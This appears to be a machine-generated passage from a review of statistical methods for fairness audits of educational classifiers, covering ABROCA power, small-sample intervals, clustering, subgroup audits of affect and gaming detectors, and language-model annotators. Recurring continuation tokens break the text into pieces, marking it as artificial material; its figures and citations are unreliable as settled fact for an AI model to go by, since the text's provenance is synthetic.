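To measure power, Borchers simulated groups with a known AUC gap and counted how often the test gave a p-value below 0.05. With 1,000 test cases, 500 in each group, power reached the usual target of 0.8 only for AUC gaps of 0.1 or more. Reaching that target for a gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 test cases. When groups, outcomes or both were split 90 to 10, power for a gap of 0.1 was still low at 2,000 test cases.

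The choice of test may be part of the problem. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for differences in a model's errors, using samples of 500. A permutation test, which also works by shuffling, had low power whatever the size of the smaller group. A fluctuation test, which looks for systematic drift in the errors as the group changes, kept high power even when the smaller group was 20% of the sample. But *FairTree* measured the model's average loss rather than ABROCA, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

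Both ABROCA simulations also omit the case for which Gardner and colleagues designed the measure, where the groups' true curves cross. The simulated groups differ only in overall AUC. The results therefore don't show how many students an auditor needs to detect crossing curves. Borchers and Baker expect these to be harder to detect, because curves that cross only by chance look much the same.

Comparing error rates at a single threshold takes a lot of data too. *KAISEN* (2026), which deals with clinical risk models, simulated a true gap of 0.05 in equalized odds. The power to detect it was 0.15 with 1,000 patients per group, 0.45 with 4,000 and 0.88 with 12,000.

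### Why 300 turns can mean 15 cases

Suppose that an auditor has 300 labelled turns from one group and that 5% of them are truly off-task. That makes 15 real cases. If the classifier finds 12, its true-positive rate is 0.80, and the textbook 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 15) = 0.20

so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.60 and 1.00. The other 285 turns don't help, because they contain no off-task talk to find. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same point about precision, for which the sample size is the number of flags. Anglin also shows that the textbook formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 1. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which pulls small-sample estimates towards 0.5. Here it runs from 0.55 to 0.93.

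Anglin calculates that a margin of 0.05 at a true-positive rate of 0.80 requires 245 real cases. At a base rate of 5%, that means labelling 4,900 turns from a single group.

A comparison between groups is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. *KAISEN* gives a formula for the smallest gap that an audit can detect with a power of 0.8:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1−p) / n)

where p is the true-positive rate and n the number of real cases in the smaller group. For p = 0.80 and n = 15 the result is 0.41. The classifier could find 80% of one group's off-task remarks and only 40% of the other's, and an audit with 15 real cases in each would still miss the gap about one time in five. Detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 250 real cases per group, or 5,000 turns.

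Rare codes are therefore the hardest to audit. Their false-positive rates are easier to estimate, because most turns don't have the code. With 285 on-task turns and a false-positive rate of 0.10, the margin of error is only 0.035.

### Turns from the same student

Even that margin is too optimistic, because it treats every turn as independent evidence. If a classifier misreads a student's way of talking once, it will probably misread it again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. For an audit it is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between students. With B turns from each student, the variance of an estimate grows by the design effect, approximately

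1 + ρ(B − 1)

If the 300 turns come from 12 students with 25 turns each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2. The 300 turns then count as about 136 independent turns. Anglin recommends a further correction for the small number of students, which lowers the figure to about 108.

The true-positive rate is calculated only from the 15 turns that are truly off-task. These average little more than one per student, so clustering hardly matters if they are evenly spread. If three students produced all 15, the rate would depend on how the classifier handles those three. Clustering affects the false-positive rate more, because each student contributes about 24 on-task turns, and the margin of error grows from 0.035 to about 0.05.

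Auditors who ignore the clustering of texts within people can be badly overconfident. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, a true rate of 0.90 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored clustering contained the true rate about 65% of the time. Sampling more people also helps more than sampling more text from each. With 400 relevant texts and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the margin of error is 0.043 if each person contributes 10 texts and 0.093 if each contributes 50.

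The clustered bootstrap deals with the problem without a formula. An ordinary bootstrap draws turns from the original sample with replacement and recomputes the measure. The clustered version draws whole students and keeps all their turns, so one student may appear twice and another not at all. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the turns within each student. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the clustered intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical intervals 94.7%. Both methods included a small adjustment for rates near 1.

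Students also share classes and teachers. Belitz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Dependencies in Classroom Settings Influence Algorithmic Bias Metrics*, object that the usual fairness measures ignore this, and use multilevel models, which estimate variation between students and between classes separately. In their model, which predicted mathematics scores from gaming the system, the classroom had a small but significant effect. The coded data behind their gaming detector contain few examples from small groups. An expert labelled 1,211 clips from 121 students and found gaming in 72. About 3.4% of the students, or four people, identified as Hispanic. At the average rate, those four would have had two or three gaming clips between them.

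### Confidence intervals or significance tests

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated a wider range of conditions and drew a different practical lesson. They created reference labels for a small group and a large one, then imitated a classifier's mistakes by flipping each label with the same probability, so that the classifier was equally accurate for both groups. The small group had between 10 and 4,000 members, and the base rate ranged from 5% to 40%. For AUC, they drew scores from two normal distributions, as Borchers and Baker had done. They repeated each combination 100 times and reported the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

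With 10 people in the small group, a base rate of 0.3 and an error rate of 0.1, the difference in false-positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. The small group has only about seven non-cases in that setting, so this range roughly corresponds to between zero and two wrong flags. The difference in AUC varied more. With 10 people, a base rate of 0.1 and a true AUC of 0.9 in both groups, it ranged from −0.339 to 0.121, because the small group's AUC depended on a single real case. The range was also lopsided, so an auditor was more likely to see a large false bias against the small group than one in its favour.

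Choi and colleagues then predicted graduation for students in a public dataset. The false-positive rate was 0.063 higher for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.028 to 0.153. The AUC was 0.032 higher for women, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. The second interval is probably too narrow, because they resampled all 3,630 students although they had set aside only 30% for testing.

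They advise researchers to use larger groups where possible, report at least two measures, and give confidence intervals instead of p-values. A p-value from a small group is often above 0.05 even when there is bias, and readers then take it as evidence that there is none. They also want researchers to ask how much bias there is and against whom, instead of whether there is any, because in their view no useful algorithm in education is entirely free of it.

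The argument for intervals is convincing when the measure is a difference between two rates. Choi and colleagues' interval for the difference in false-positive rates includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 15 percentage points. The model might therefore wrongly predict graduation for a much larger share of the women who drop out than of the men who do, and reporting only "not significant" would have hidden that possibility. An interval also shows the result of the test, since a 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant result at the 5% level. Choi and colleagues read their intervals this way.

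Borchers argues for testing because researchers already use ABROCA to declare models fair or unfair, so they need some protection against mistaking noise for bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case against fixed cut-offs, such as treating any gap above 0.2 as unfair. That cut-off is the same for a group of 10 as for a group of 10,000, while a test requires a larger gap in the smaller group to find bias. A school must also decide whether to use the classifier, and an estimate of the gap's size doesn't settle that without a threshold.

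The case for a significance test is stronger for ABROCA because it can't fall below zero. Its confidence interval will lie above zero even when there is no bias, as it did in Borchers and Baker's simulation with 100 test cases. An auditor therefore has to compare the observed value with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the group labels. For true-positive and false-positive rates, a confidence interval for the difference between groups is more informative than a test.

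Choi and colleagues' advice for very small samples is weaker. They suggest bootstrapping the existing data if more can't be collected, but resampling can't supply cases that the sample never contained. For example, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.95 will find every real case in about 60% of samples that contain 10 of them. Every resample is then perfect too, so a basic bootstrap gives an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which excludes the true rate. Anglin found that these intervals contained the true value only 38% of the time. The variant that Choi and colleagues use does better, but its intervals still miss the true value too often in samples below about 50 when the rate is high. Anglin recommends adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that bootstrap intervals for small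 groups with rare outcomes are often off-centre and too narrow, and it recommends Bayesian estimates when any count is in single digits.

### Many groups and overlapping groups

Most audits compare more than two groups on more than one measure. If a classifier is fair and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. This lowers statistical power, which is already low for small groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. The expected share of false alarms among the significant results is then at most 5%.

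Confidence intervals also need a correction when an audit covers many groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to obtain bounds for all of them at once. The auditor records the largest deviation in any group for each resample, then makes the margins wide enough to cover it in, say, 95% of resamples.

Neither correction solves the problem of groups that are too small, and combining attributes shrinks groups quickly. Suppose that a sample has 6,000 labelled turns, that 10% come from Black students, half of those from girls, and a fifth of those from girls who are still learning English. This leaves 60 turns and, at a base rate of 5%, three real cases. The true-positive rate can then only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that sample size alone can distort classification measures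 in this way when groups differ greatly in size.

Ferrara and colleagues calculate the sample size below which a test for unequal flagging rates can't detect anything. If a classifier labels 10% of all turns as reasoning, a group with no turns labelled as reasoning needs at least 35 independent turns before the difference is significant. With 34 turns, even a classifier that never recognised reasoning in that group would pass. In a simulation for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the method detected a gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, and collecting more data or pooling it with related groups. However, pooling may hide a problem specific to Black girls in an average for all girls.

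### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "fair"

Suppose a classifier's true detection rate is 80% for one group's off-task remarks and 60% for another's. A test with 15 of these remarks from each group will detect the difference only about one time in four. If auditors treated a failure to detect a difference as evidence of fairness, a developer could make a classifier look fair by testing it on fewer students. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) addresses this incentive by building fairness measures from hypothesis tests in a way that rewards collecting more data.

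To support a claim of fairness, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable gap and show that the whole confidence interval for the real gap lies within that tolerance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a health-care audit in which Anterior checks its intervals against a tolerance band and treats a comparison with a power below 0.8 as inconclusive.

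This standard requires a lot of data for rare talk codes. With a tolerance of 0.10 and true-positive rates of 0.80, an auditor needs at least 123 real cases in each group, or about 2,500 turns per group at a base rate of 5%, even if the two observed rates are identical. The tolerance is a judgement about harm, and Borchers declines to propose a general one because it depends on the stakes and costs of the intervention.

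### An audit that follows these recommendations

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed their audit in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* around Borchers and Baker's warnings. They studied deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network predicts from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. This method predicts answers rather than labelling talk, but the statistical problems are the same. They audited four models on answers from 118,971 users of Eedi, a mathematics platform, and on assessment results from 19,822 Open University students.

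Dang and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 20 students or 200 test predictions. They computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping whole students and p-values by shuffling group labels between students, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 44 tests. On Eedi, the ABROCA between pupils eligible for free school meals, a sign of poverty, and other pupils ranged from 0.018 to 0.023 and was significant for every model. The test set had more than 250,000 predictions for the eligible pupils. At the Open University, the differences between age groups were significant for all four models before the correction but for none after it.

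Their comparison of students from poorer and middling areas at the Open University shows why ABROCA needs a significance test. For one model, ABROCA was 0.004, with a bootstrap interval from 0.005 to 0.016. The interval excluded both zero and the estimate itself, yet the p-value was 0.87.

Dang and colleagues also computed ABROCA separately for 195 mathematical skills on Eedi. Shuffled groups of the same sizes gave a median of 0.018, a value that was clear evidence of a gap in the full test set. The real median was 0.029, and 39 skills remained significant after correction. They call 39 an upper bound because for these tests they shuffled single answers rather than students, which ignores the clustering of answers by student.

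Even with large samples and careful tests, an audit's result can depend on a judgement about where to set a threshold. Dang and colleagues had counted an Open University assessment as correct if it scored at least 70. At that threshold the gender gap was significant for all four models before correction. At a threshold of 60 it was significant for none, and at 40, the official pass mark, it was significant for all four again and about twice as large.

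## Subgroup audits of trained detectors of behaviour and emotion

Developers train a detector on one set of students, and schools then use it on others. The earliest audits of such detectors therefore tested whether they still worked for populations missing from the training data.

### Urban, suburban and rural students

Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, studied detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration (being absorbed in the work) for students who used ASSISTments. They trained detectors on urban, suburban or rural students and tested them on all three populations. The detectors were generally more accurate for new students from the population they were trained on than for the other two. They carried over better between urban and suburban students than to rural ones. Training on all three populations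 together helped, but the detectors still didn't work equally well for everyone.

A developer who collects observations only in city schools can therefore report good accuracy on held-out students without knowing how accurate the detector will be in a rural school.

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found a much more reassuring result in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*. They grouped 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform over a school year into clusters by demographic features and typical use of the platform. Models trained on one cluster performed about as well on the others, and giving each cluster its own model brought only a small advantage.

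Part of the difference may come from sample size. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, models with fewer than 1,500 training cases were unstable, which made their transfer to other groups hard to interpret. Live observation is slow, so studies that rely on it tend to be small. One set of ASSISTments detectors from the same period was trained on data from 229 students, according to D'Mello and Jensen's *Emotional Learning Analytics* (2022). But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because an unstable detector should also do badly on new students from its own population.

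The inputs also differed. Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019), in *Time to Scale*, had built the models for this platform, Algebra Nation, from generic actions such as watching a video or taking a quiz. Their algebra model worked for a separate set of 28,458 geometry students too. Detectors for ASSISTments typically use hint requests and response times, which may depend more on local habits. If a teacher tells the class to ask for hints freely, a hint request is weaker evidence of confusion.

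Low accuracy makes equal performance across groups easier to achieve. In the Algebra Nation data, the correlation between predicted and reported states ranged from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness and averaged 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The Algebra Nation labels came from students' own reports, whereas the ASSISTments labels came from classroom observers, whose judgements may differ between types of school.

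How the researchers drew the groups probably matters most. Urban and rural students go to different schools, with different teachers, equipment and routines, so many things change at once when a detector trained in one setting is used in the other. A cluster based partly on platform use can mix students from many kinds of school. If rural students were spread over several clusters, a detector that failed in rural schools could still look equally good in every cluster. The 2014 comparison is more relevant to a school considering a detector built elsewhere, although it rests on less evidence.

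### Carelessness and gaming in one school district

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) audited a detector of careless errors in MATHia. A coder who sees a wrong answer can't tell whether the student was careless or didn't know how to solve the problem, so the reference labels came from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a statistical model that uses a student's right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that she knows a skill. If she gets one question wrong and the next two on the same skill right, she probably knew the skill and slipped. The label is the probability that a wrong answer was such a slip.

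This calculation needs the student's later answers, so it can't run during a lesson. The researchers therefore trained a random forest to predict the label from the student's activity so far, such as time spent, hints requested and past errors.

The data came from 5,856 students at 12 middle and high schools in one district in the northeastern United States. The correlation between the detector's output and the labels was 0.840 overall. Among racial and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.828 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students to 0.848 for students of more than one race. It was 0.834 for English learners and 0.842 for other students. Zambrano and colleagues also checked intersecting groups with at least ten students. The lowest correlation was 0.815, for the ten economically disadvantaged Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students.

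They then left each group out of the training data and tested the detector on it. For single groups, the correlation never fell more than 0.02 below the overall figure. Even when trained only on the 838 students with special needs, the detector reached a correlation of 0.821 for all the others. The lowest correlation for a combination of groups was 0.811, again for economically disadvantaged Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. In this district, leaving a group out of the training data did little to worsen the detector's performance for that group.

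Zambrano and colleagues think the gaps are small because the dataset is large and the students shared schools. MATHia's developers have also spent years adjusting its content to fit Bayesian knowledge tracing. The district is unusual because 61% of the students were African American, so the detector had plenty of data on a group that is often a small minority in such datasets. It worked just as well for the 14% who were white.

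These results are limited because the labels came from the knowledge model. If an English learner misreads a word problem, works out what the wording means, and gets the next two right, the knowledge model will label her first answer a probable slip. The random forest will learn to do the same, and the audit will count their agreement as a success. Zambrano and colleagues first checked that the knowledge model predicted right and wrong answers about equally well for every group, with AUCs between 0.769 and 0.790, but a model can predict that an answer will be wrong without identifying the reason.

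Belitz and colleagues trained a gaming detector on hand-coded clips from 121 students, then applied it to 6.3 million clips from the same district's 5,856 students. The predicted gaming rate was 21.9%, compared with 6.2% in the hand-coded clips. They attribute the higher rate to a training step that adds artificial examples of the rarer class until both classes are equally common.

The predicted rate of gaming the system was 24.1% for Hispanic students, 22.4% for African American students, 20.5% for white students and 15.9% for Asian students. It was 23.4% for boys and 21.0% for girls. Nobody had coded the clips in this larger dataset, so there is no way to tell whether Hispanic students really gamed the system more often. The training data included only a few Hispanic students and about two Asian students.

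Belitz and colleagues tested for bias at a later step, where they used the gaming predictions to estimate each student's score on the state mathematics test. Boys and girls had almost the same average score, 481.2 and 481.4, but the model predicted averages of 479.9 for boys and 482.8 for girls. A gap of three points can move a student into a different achievement category. The detector may have over-reported gaming among boys, or boys may have gamed more often without it lowering their scores as much. To find out, researchers would have to code a new sample of clips from boys and girls and compare the detector's error rates.

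### Forum posts by second-language speakers

It is easier to see why classifiers of written language might treat groups differently. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Classifiers of Educational Forum Posts*, Sha, Rakovic and colleagues used 3,703 forum posts from Monash University in Australia. The task was to separate posts about course content, such as a question about regression, from posts about matters such as due dates. A junior member of the teaching staff labelled the posts and two senior ones reviewed the labels. Instructors would use such a classifier to find posts that need a quick answer, so a student may wait longer if the classifier mislabels their question.

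Sha and colleagues trained six classifiers and tested them on a random 20% of the posts. The average ABROCA was 0.024 between male and female students and 0.058 between first-language and second-language English speakers. Most classifiers favoured the first-language speakers.

The test set had about 740 posts. Judging by Borchers and Baker's simulations, the average ABROCA for sex is no larger than chance alone would produce in a test set of that size. The average for language is larger, and the support vector machine, one of the more accurate classifiers, had an ABROCA of 0.069 for language and 0.007 for sex. A real language gap is plausible, but the agreement among the classifiers adds less support than it seems to, because all six labelled the same posts.

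Sha and colleagues also trained the classifiers on equal numbers of posts from each group and report that this greatly improved fairness. But second-language speakers wrote 2,112 posts and first-language speakers 1,585, so equalising the numbers meant discarding posts by second-language speakers, the group that most of the classifiers performed worse for. It isn't clear why this would help them, and chance could easily move ABROCA by a few hundredths in a test set of this size. The shorter posts of second-language speakers may better explain the gap. They averaged 121 words, compared with 146 for first-language speakers, so the classifiers had less text to work with.

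### Groups drawn from students' own descriptions

All these audits relied on categories that someone other than the students had chosen. Belitz and colleagues report that many of the district's Black students are first- or second-generation immigrants from distinct Caribbean and West African communities, with different home languages, but the records list them all as "African American". The district also has many students from Brazil, whom it doesn't record as Hispanic.

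Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, based their categories on how students described themselves. They gave 219 middle school students in a small northeastern city the Twenty Statements Test, in which a person answers the question "Who am I?" twenty times. Some students mentioned gender, race or nationality, while others wrote that they were "good at math", "kind", "rude" or "smart". The researchers sorted the answers into five categories: gender, race or nationality, learner identity, interpersonal style and sense of competence. When a student's answers within a category conflicted, they used the majority.

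Certified observers separately recorded the emotions of 163 students as they worked in MATHia. The counts for the five emotions add up to 830 observations, although the paper gives the total as 591, which is the count for engaged concentration alone. There were 109 observations of confusion, 86 of boredom, 42 of frustration and only 2 of delight, too few to build a detector. The detectors for the other four emotions used 157 features of the students' logged actions, mainly from the 20 seconds before each observation. Nasiar and colleagues tried five algorithms for each emotion, always testing on students who weren't in the training data, and kept the best. AUCs ranged from 0.65 for confusion to 0.74 for frustration, which is typical for detectors of this kind.

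The audit included the 95 students with both kinds of data and examined every group of at least ten. Nasiar and colleagues treated a difference of 0.1 or more in AUC, or in F1 weighted by class frequency, as a sign of bias. They also computed MADD, the difference between two groups' score distributions, with a threshold of 1.

The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. For students from one West African country (the paper does not name it, to protect the district's identity), the AUC was 0.55, hardly better than guessing. For students who named another race or nationality, it was 0.66. An audit based on school records would have placed the West African students in a much larger group and could have missed how poorly the detector worked for them.

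The table below gives the results for learner identity, which no census category covers. Its columns separate students who described themselves as good students or good at mathematics, those who were negative about school or mathematics, those who were neutral ("student"), and those who didn't mention the subject.

| AUC of detector | Positive (36) | Negative (10) | Neutral (10) | Not mentioned (127) |
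|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Confusion | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Frustration | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The boredom detector performed worst for students who saw themselves as good students. Performance also differed by interpersonal style. Among students who called themselves nice, kind or respectful, the AUC was 0.78 for confusion and 0.56 for frustration, compared with 0.58 and 0.75 among students who did not. AUC differed by less than 0.1 between groups defined by sense of competence, and MADD was below 1 in every comparison.

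Nasiar and colleagues conclude that detector performance varied more by learner identity than by gender or race. In their comparisons of AUC and F1, 13 of the 48 differences between learner identity groups reached 0.1, compared with 7 of the 48 for gender and race. But 12 of the 13 involve one of the two learner identity groups with only ten students. The AUC of 0.94 for frustration comes from one of these groups. There were 42 observations of frustration among 163 students, so ten students would have had two or three at the average rate. An AUC based on so few cases could take almost any value by chance.

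The remaining difference is the most credible, because it is between the two largest groups. The AUC for boredom was 0.56 for students with a positive learner identity and 0.72 for those who didn't mention the subject. Assuming that observations were independent and that both groups had the average number per student, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.16, as large as the difference. The true margin is probably wider. The group sizes in the paper add up to 183, but only 95 students entered the analysis, so the groups compared may have been smaller. Nasiar and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their differences as signals for further checks in larger samples.

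The "not mentioned" groups are harder to interpret. Of the 183 students in the table of group sizes, 149 didn't mention their gender. That group presumably contains both boys and girls, so the audit compares only the girls and boys who mentioned their gender. Nasiar and colleagues point out that students may leave out an identity for fear of stigma or because of their immigration status, and that some cultures discourage children from praising themselves. Linking the answers to school records would help separate these explanations.

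The method is still useful for finding groups that an auditor would not have thought to check. A larger study could then test a specific prediction, such as that boredom detectors work poorly for students who see themselves as good at school.

*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (2026) uses a dataset that combines classroom video with smartwatch readings. Computer-vision software inferred the gender and ethnicity labels from the students' faces. These labels allow an audit without asking anyone for demographic information, but the software may misjudge some groups more often than others. Its mistakes would put students in the wrong groups, which could hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

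### Cameras and skin tone

Emotion detection from video, which European Union law now largely bans in schools, may not work equally well on every face. *Challenges of Applying Computer Vision for Emotion Detection in Educational Settings* (2025) notes that developers usually train these models on adult faces in controlled settings. Students in a classroom are younger, move around and sit at odd angles to the camera.

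Ashwin and Biswas (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, studied video of 41 students in a science learning program and 12 in a class where learning involved physical movement. According to Nasiar and colleagues' summary, the models misclassified students with darker skin more often. The EngageAI Institute's *Addressing Biases in AI Emotion Recognition for Education Equity* (2024) describes the two remedies. One adds demographic information to the emotion classifier, and the other trains the classifier not to rely too heavily on sensitive attributes.

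*Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) is the larger successor, with 69 students aged 11 to 18 in three classroom settings. The researchers tested two research models, EmoNet and HSEmotion, and a commercial product, iMotions, all of which estimate valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is) from a face. They grouped the students by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The table gives the average absolute error in valence.

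| Skin type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 0.179 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.220 | 0.230 |
| HSEmotion | 0.211 | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| iMotions | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.312 |

For all three models, the error rises with each darker skin type, growing by 24% to 30% between the lightest and the darkest. Errors in arousal follow the same pattern. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, also roughly doubles from type I to type VI. The choice of model affects accuracy even more than skin type does, since EmoNet is more accurate for the darkest skin than iMotions is for the lightest.

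Sadashiva and colleagues then retrained part of the network on a wider variety of images, which cut the gap between types I and VI from 0.06 to 0.03. Such retraining takes little computation because most of the network stays fixed.

The study analysed about 55,000 video frames of only 69 people, about a dozen for each skin type. The settings could also account for part of the gap, since estimates were less stable in the movement-based class, which used four cameras, than in a game that students played at laptops. If more of the darker-skinned students were in that class, some of the error would come from the cameras. To separate such influences, the researchers compared pairs of frames that differed in one factor at a time. Skin tone had a large effect on the models' estimates, but lighting and camera angle had slightly larger effects.

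The absolute errors in the table don't show whether a model rated students as happier or unhappier than they were. If it rated a darker-skinned student as unhappier than she was, a teacher might intervene needlessly, and if it rated her as happier, the teacher might overlook a problem. An auditor could find which way a model tends to err by averaging the errors with their signs.

D'Mello and Jensen describe face-based detectors that Bosch, D'Mello and others built from video of 137 students playing a physics game. The detectors generalised across genders and ethnicities, perhaps because they were trained on students in a classroom like the one where they were tested. But the software could find a face in only 65% of cases. If it failed more often with darker skin or poor lighting, the affected students would be missing from the comparison. An audit of camera-based detectors therefore has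 to report how often the software found no face in each group, as well as the errors for the faces it found.

### Causes, labels and effects on students

The audits in this section are retrospective. They compare a detector's performance across groups using existing data. With enough data, this can establish that a gap exists in a given population, how large it is and which group is worse off.

The cause is harder to establish. If the confusion detector's AUC of 0.55 for West African students is real, the training data may have contained too few of them, or the observers may have found their confusion harder to recognise. These students may also have reacted to confusion differently, for instance by asking a neighbour instead of requesting a hint, so that the logs did not record it. The first problem calls for more data, the second for different observers and the third for different inputs.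 Leaving a group out of the training data, as Zambrano and colleagues did, tests only the first explanation.

A retrospective audit also treats the reference labels as correct, so it can't detect bias in them. If observers had missed much of the West African students' confusion, a detector that recognised it would score badly, because its correct labels would count as false positives. Adding more students labelled in the same way would not solve this.

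How much students gain or lose from a gap in accuracy depends on what the software does with a label, so measuring it takes an experiment. D'Mello and Jensen describe one by Forbes-Riley and Litman, who randomly assigned 72 learners to three versions of a physics tutoring program that detected uncertainty in spoken answers. One version gave extra explanation when a student sounded uncertain, one gave it at random moments, and one didn't respond to uncertainty at all. The random version shows the effect of a detector with no accuracy. Students whose program responded to their uncertainty learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

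In another experiment, with 84 learners, a tutoring program responded to signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. It helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second half-hour session, and it was less effective for those who knew more. Two groups could therefore receive equally accurate labels and benefit unequally. A group with less accurate labels might also lose very little if the program's responses to those labels weren't much use.

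## Comparisons of language-model annotators with human coders, group by group

The detectors in the audits above give each clip or post a score, and most fairness measures compare those scores or the curves built from them. A language-model annotator usually returns only a category. Researchers who want to compare its errors across groups have therefore borrowed methods from educational testing, where publishers have long had to check scoring software against human markers.

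### Labels without scores

Without scores, nobody can compute ABROCA or the AUC gap, and each group has only one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates for each code. A developer also can't correct a gap by giving each group its own threshold, and can change only the prompt, the examples in it and the model.

Some researchers have looked for a substitute score in the model's own explanations. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, asked four models to label teachers' talk moves and briefly explain each label, which produced 30,300 labelled examples. They trained a random forest to predict from the explanation alone whether the label was right, and it reached an F1 of 0.83. Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to hedge with words such as "might" and "could". An auditor could use the forest's prediction as a score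 and draw a curve from it. But the prompt asked for an explanation only when the model had found a talk move, so the moves it overlooked would have no score. Training the forest also required thousands of human-checked labels.

The codes usually have no order. If a program gives an essay 3 points and a person gives it 4, the program was one point too harsh, and averaging such differences shows whether it is harsher on one group. But if a model labels a chat message "sharing information" and a person labels it "acknowledging", the model's label is wrong, but not too high or too low. An auditor therefore has to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question. Five codes and four groups produce 20 true-positive rates and 20 false-positive rates, some of them based on a handful of turns.

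Finally, chat turns are clustered in teams as well as in people, so an auditor has to resample or model both.

### Prompts and model versions

Unlike a trained detector, which stays the same until someone retrains it, a language-model annotator becomes a new instrument each time someone edits the prompt, changes a setting or moves to a newer version of the model.

Changes to the labelling procedure or the prompt can make a large difference to F1. *Optimizing LLM Annotation of Classroom Discourse through Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2026) compared different ways of having several models label the same 800 teacher remarks. For the talk move "keeping everyone together", a Gemini model that labelled each remark once reached an F1 of 0.22. When the model also checked its own label against the definition, and another model then settled the remaining disagreements,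 F1 rose to 0.56. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) used GPT-5.1 on student talk, and rewording the definitions in the prompt raised F1 for the code "claim" by 0.10.

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the persona assigned in the prompt. Both affected how often several model coders agreed with each other, with little gain in accuracy. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Pipeline for Multi-Class SRL Classification*, Kissmehl, Viberg and colleagues found that the framing of the task matters more for more complex constructs. In the earlier accuracy study by Hao and colleagues, newer reasoning models did not always code better than older ones, and refining the prompt helped only sometimes.

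A change in the direction of a model's errors is worse for fairness than a change in their number. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer students' learning styles from short dialogues. When classifying students as active or reflective, the two models leaned in opposite directions. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce such leanings and sometimes strengthened them. If a school switched from one model to the other, a group of students that had been classified as reflective too often could start being classified as active too often, although the students hadn't changed. An audit therefore applies only to the combination of prompt, settings and model version it tested. A school that expects to upgrade needs to keep its human-coded sample, with the demographic data attached,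 and repeat the audit after each upgrade.

### From essay scores to chat codes

Publishers of large tests had to decide much earlier when software could score essays and other written answers. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) lists five things a publisher should check: whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores agree with human scores, whether they relate sensibly to independent measures, whether they hold up across tasks and versions of the test, and what consequences automated scoring has for subgroups of test takers.

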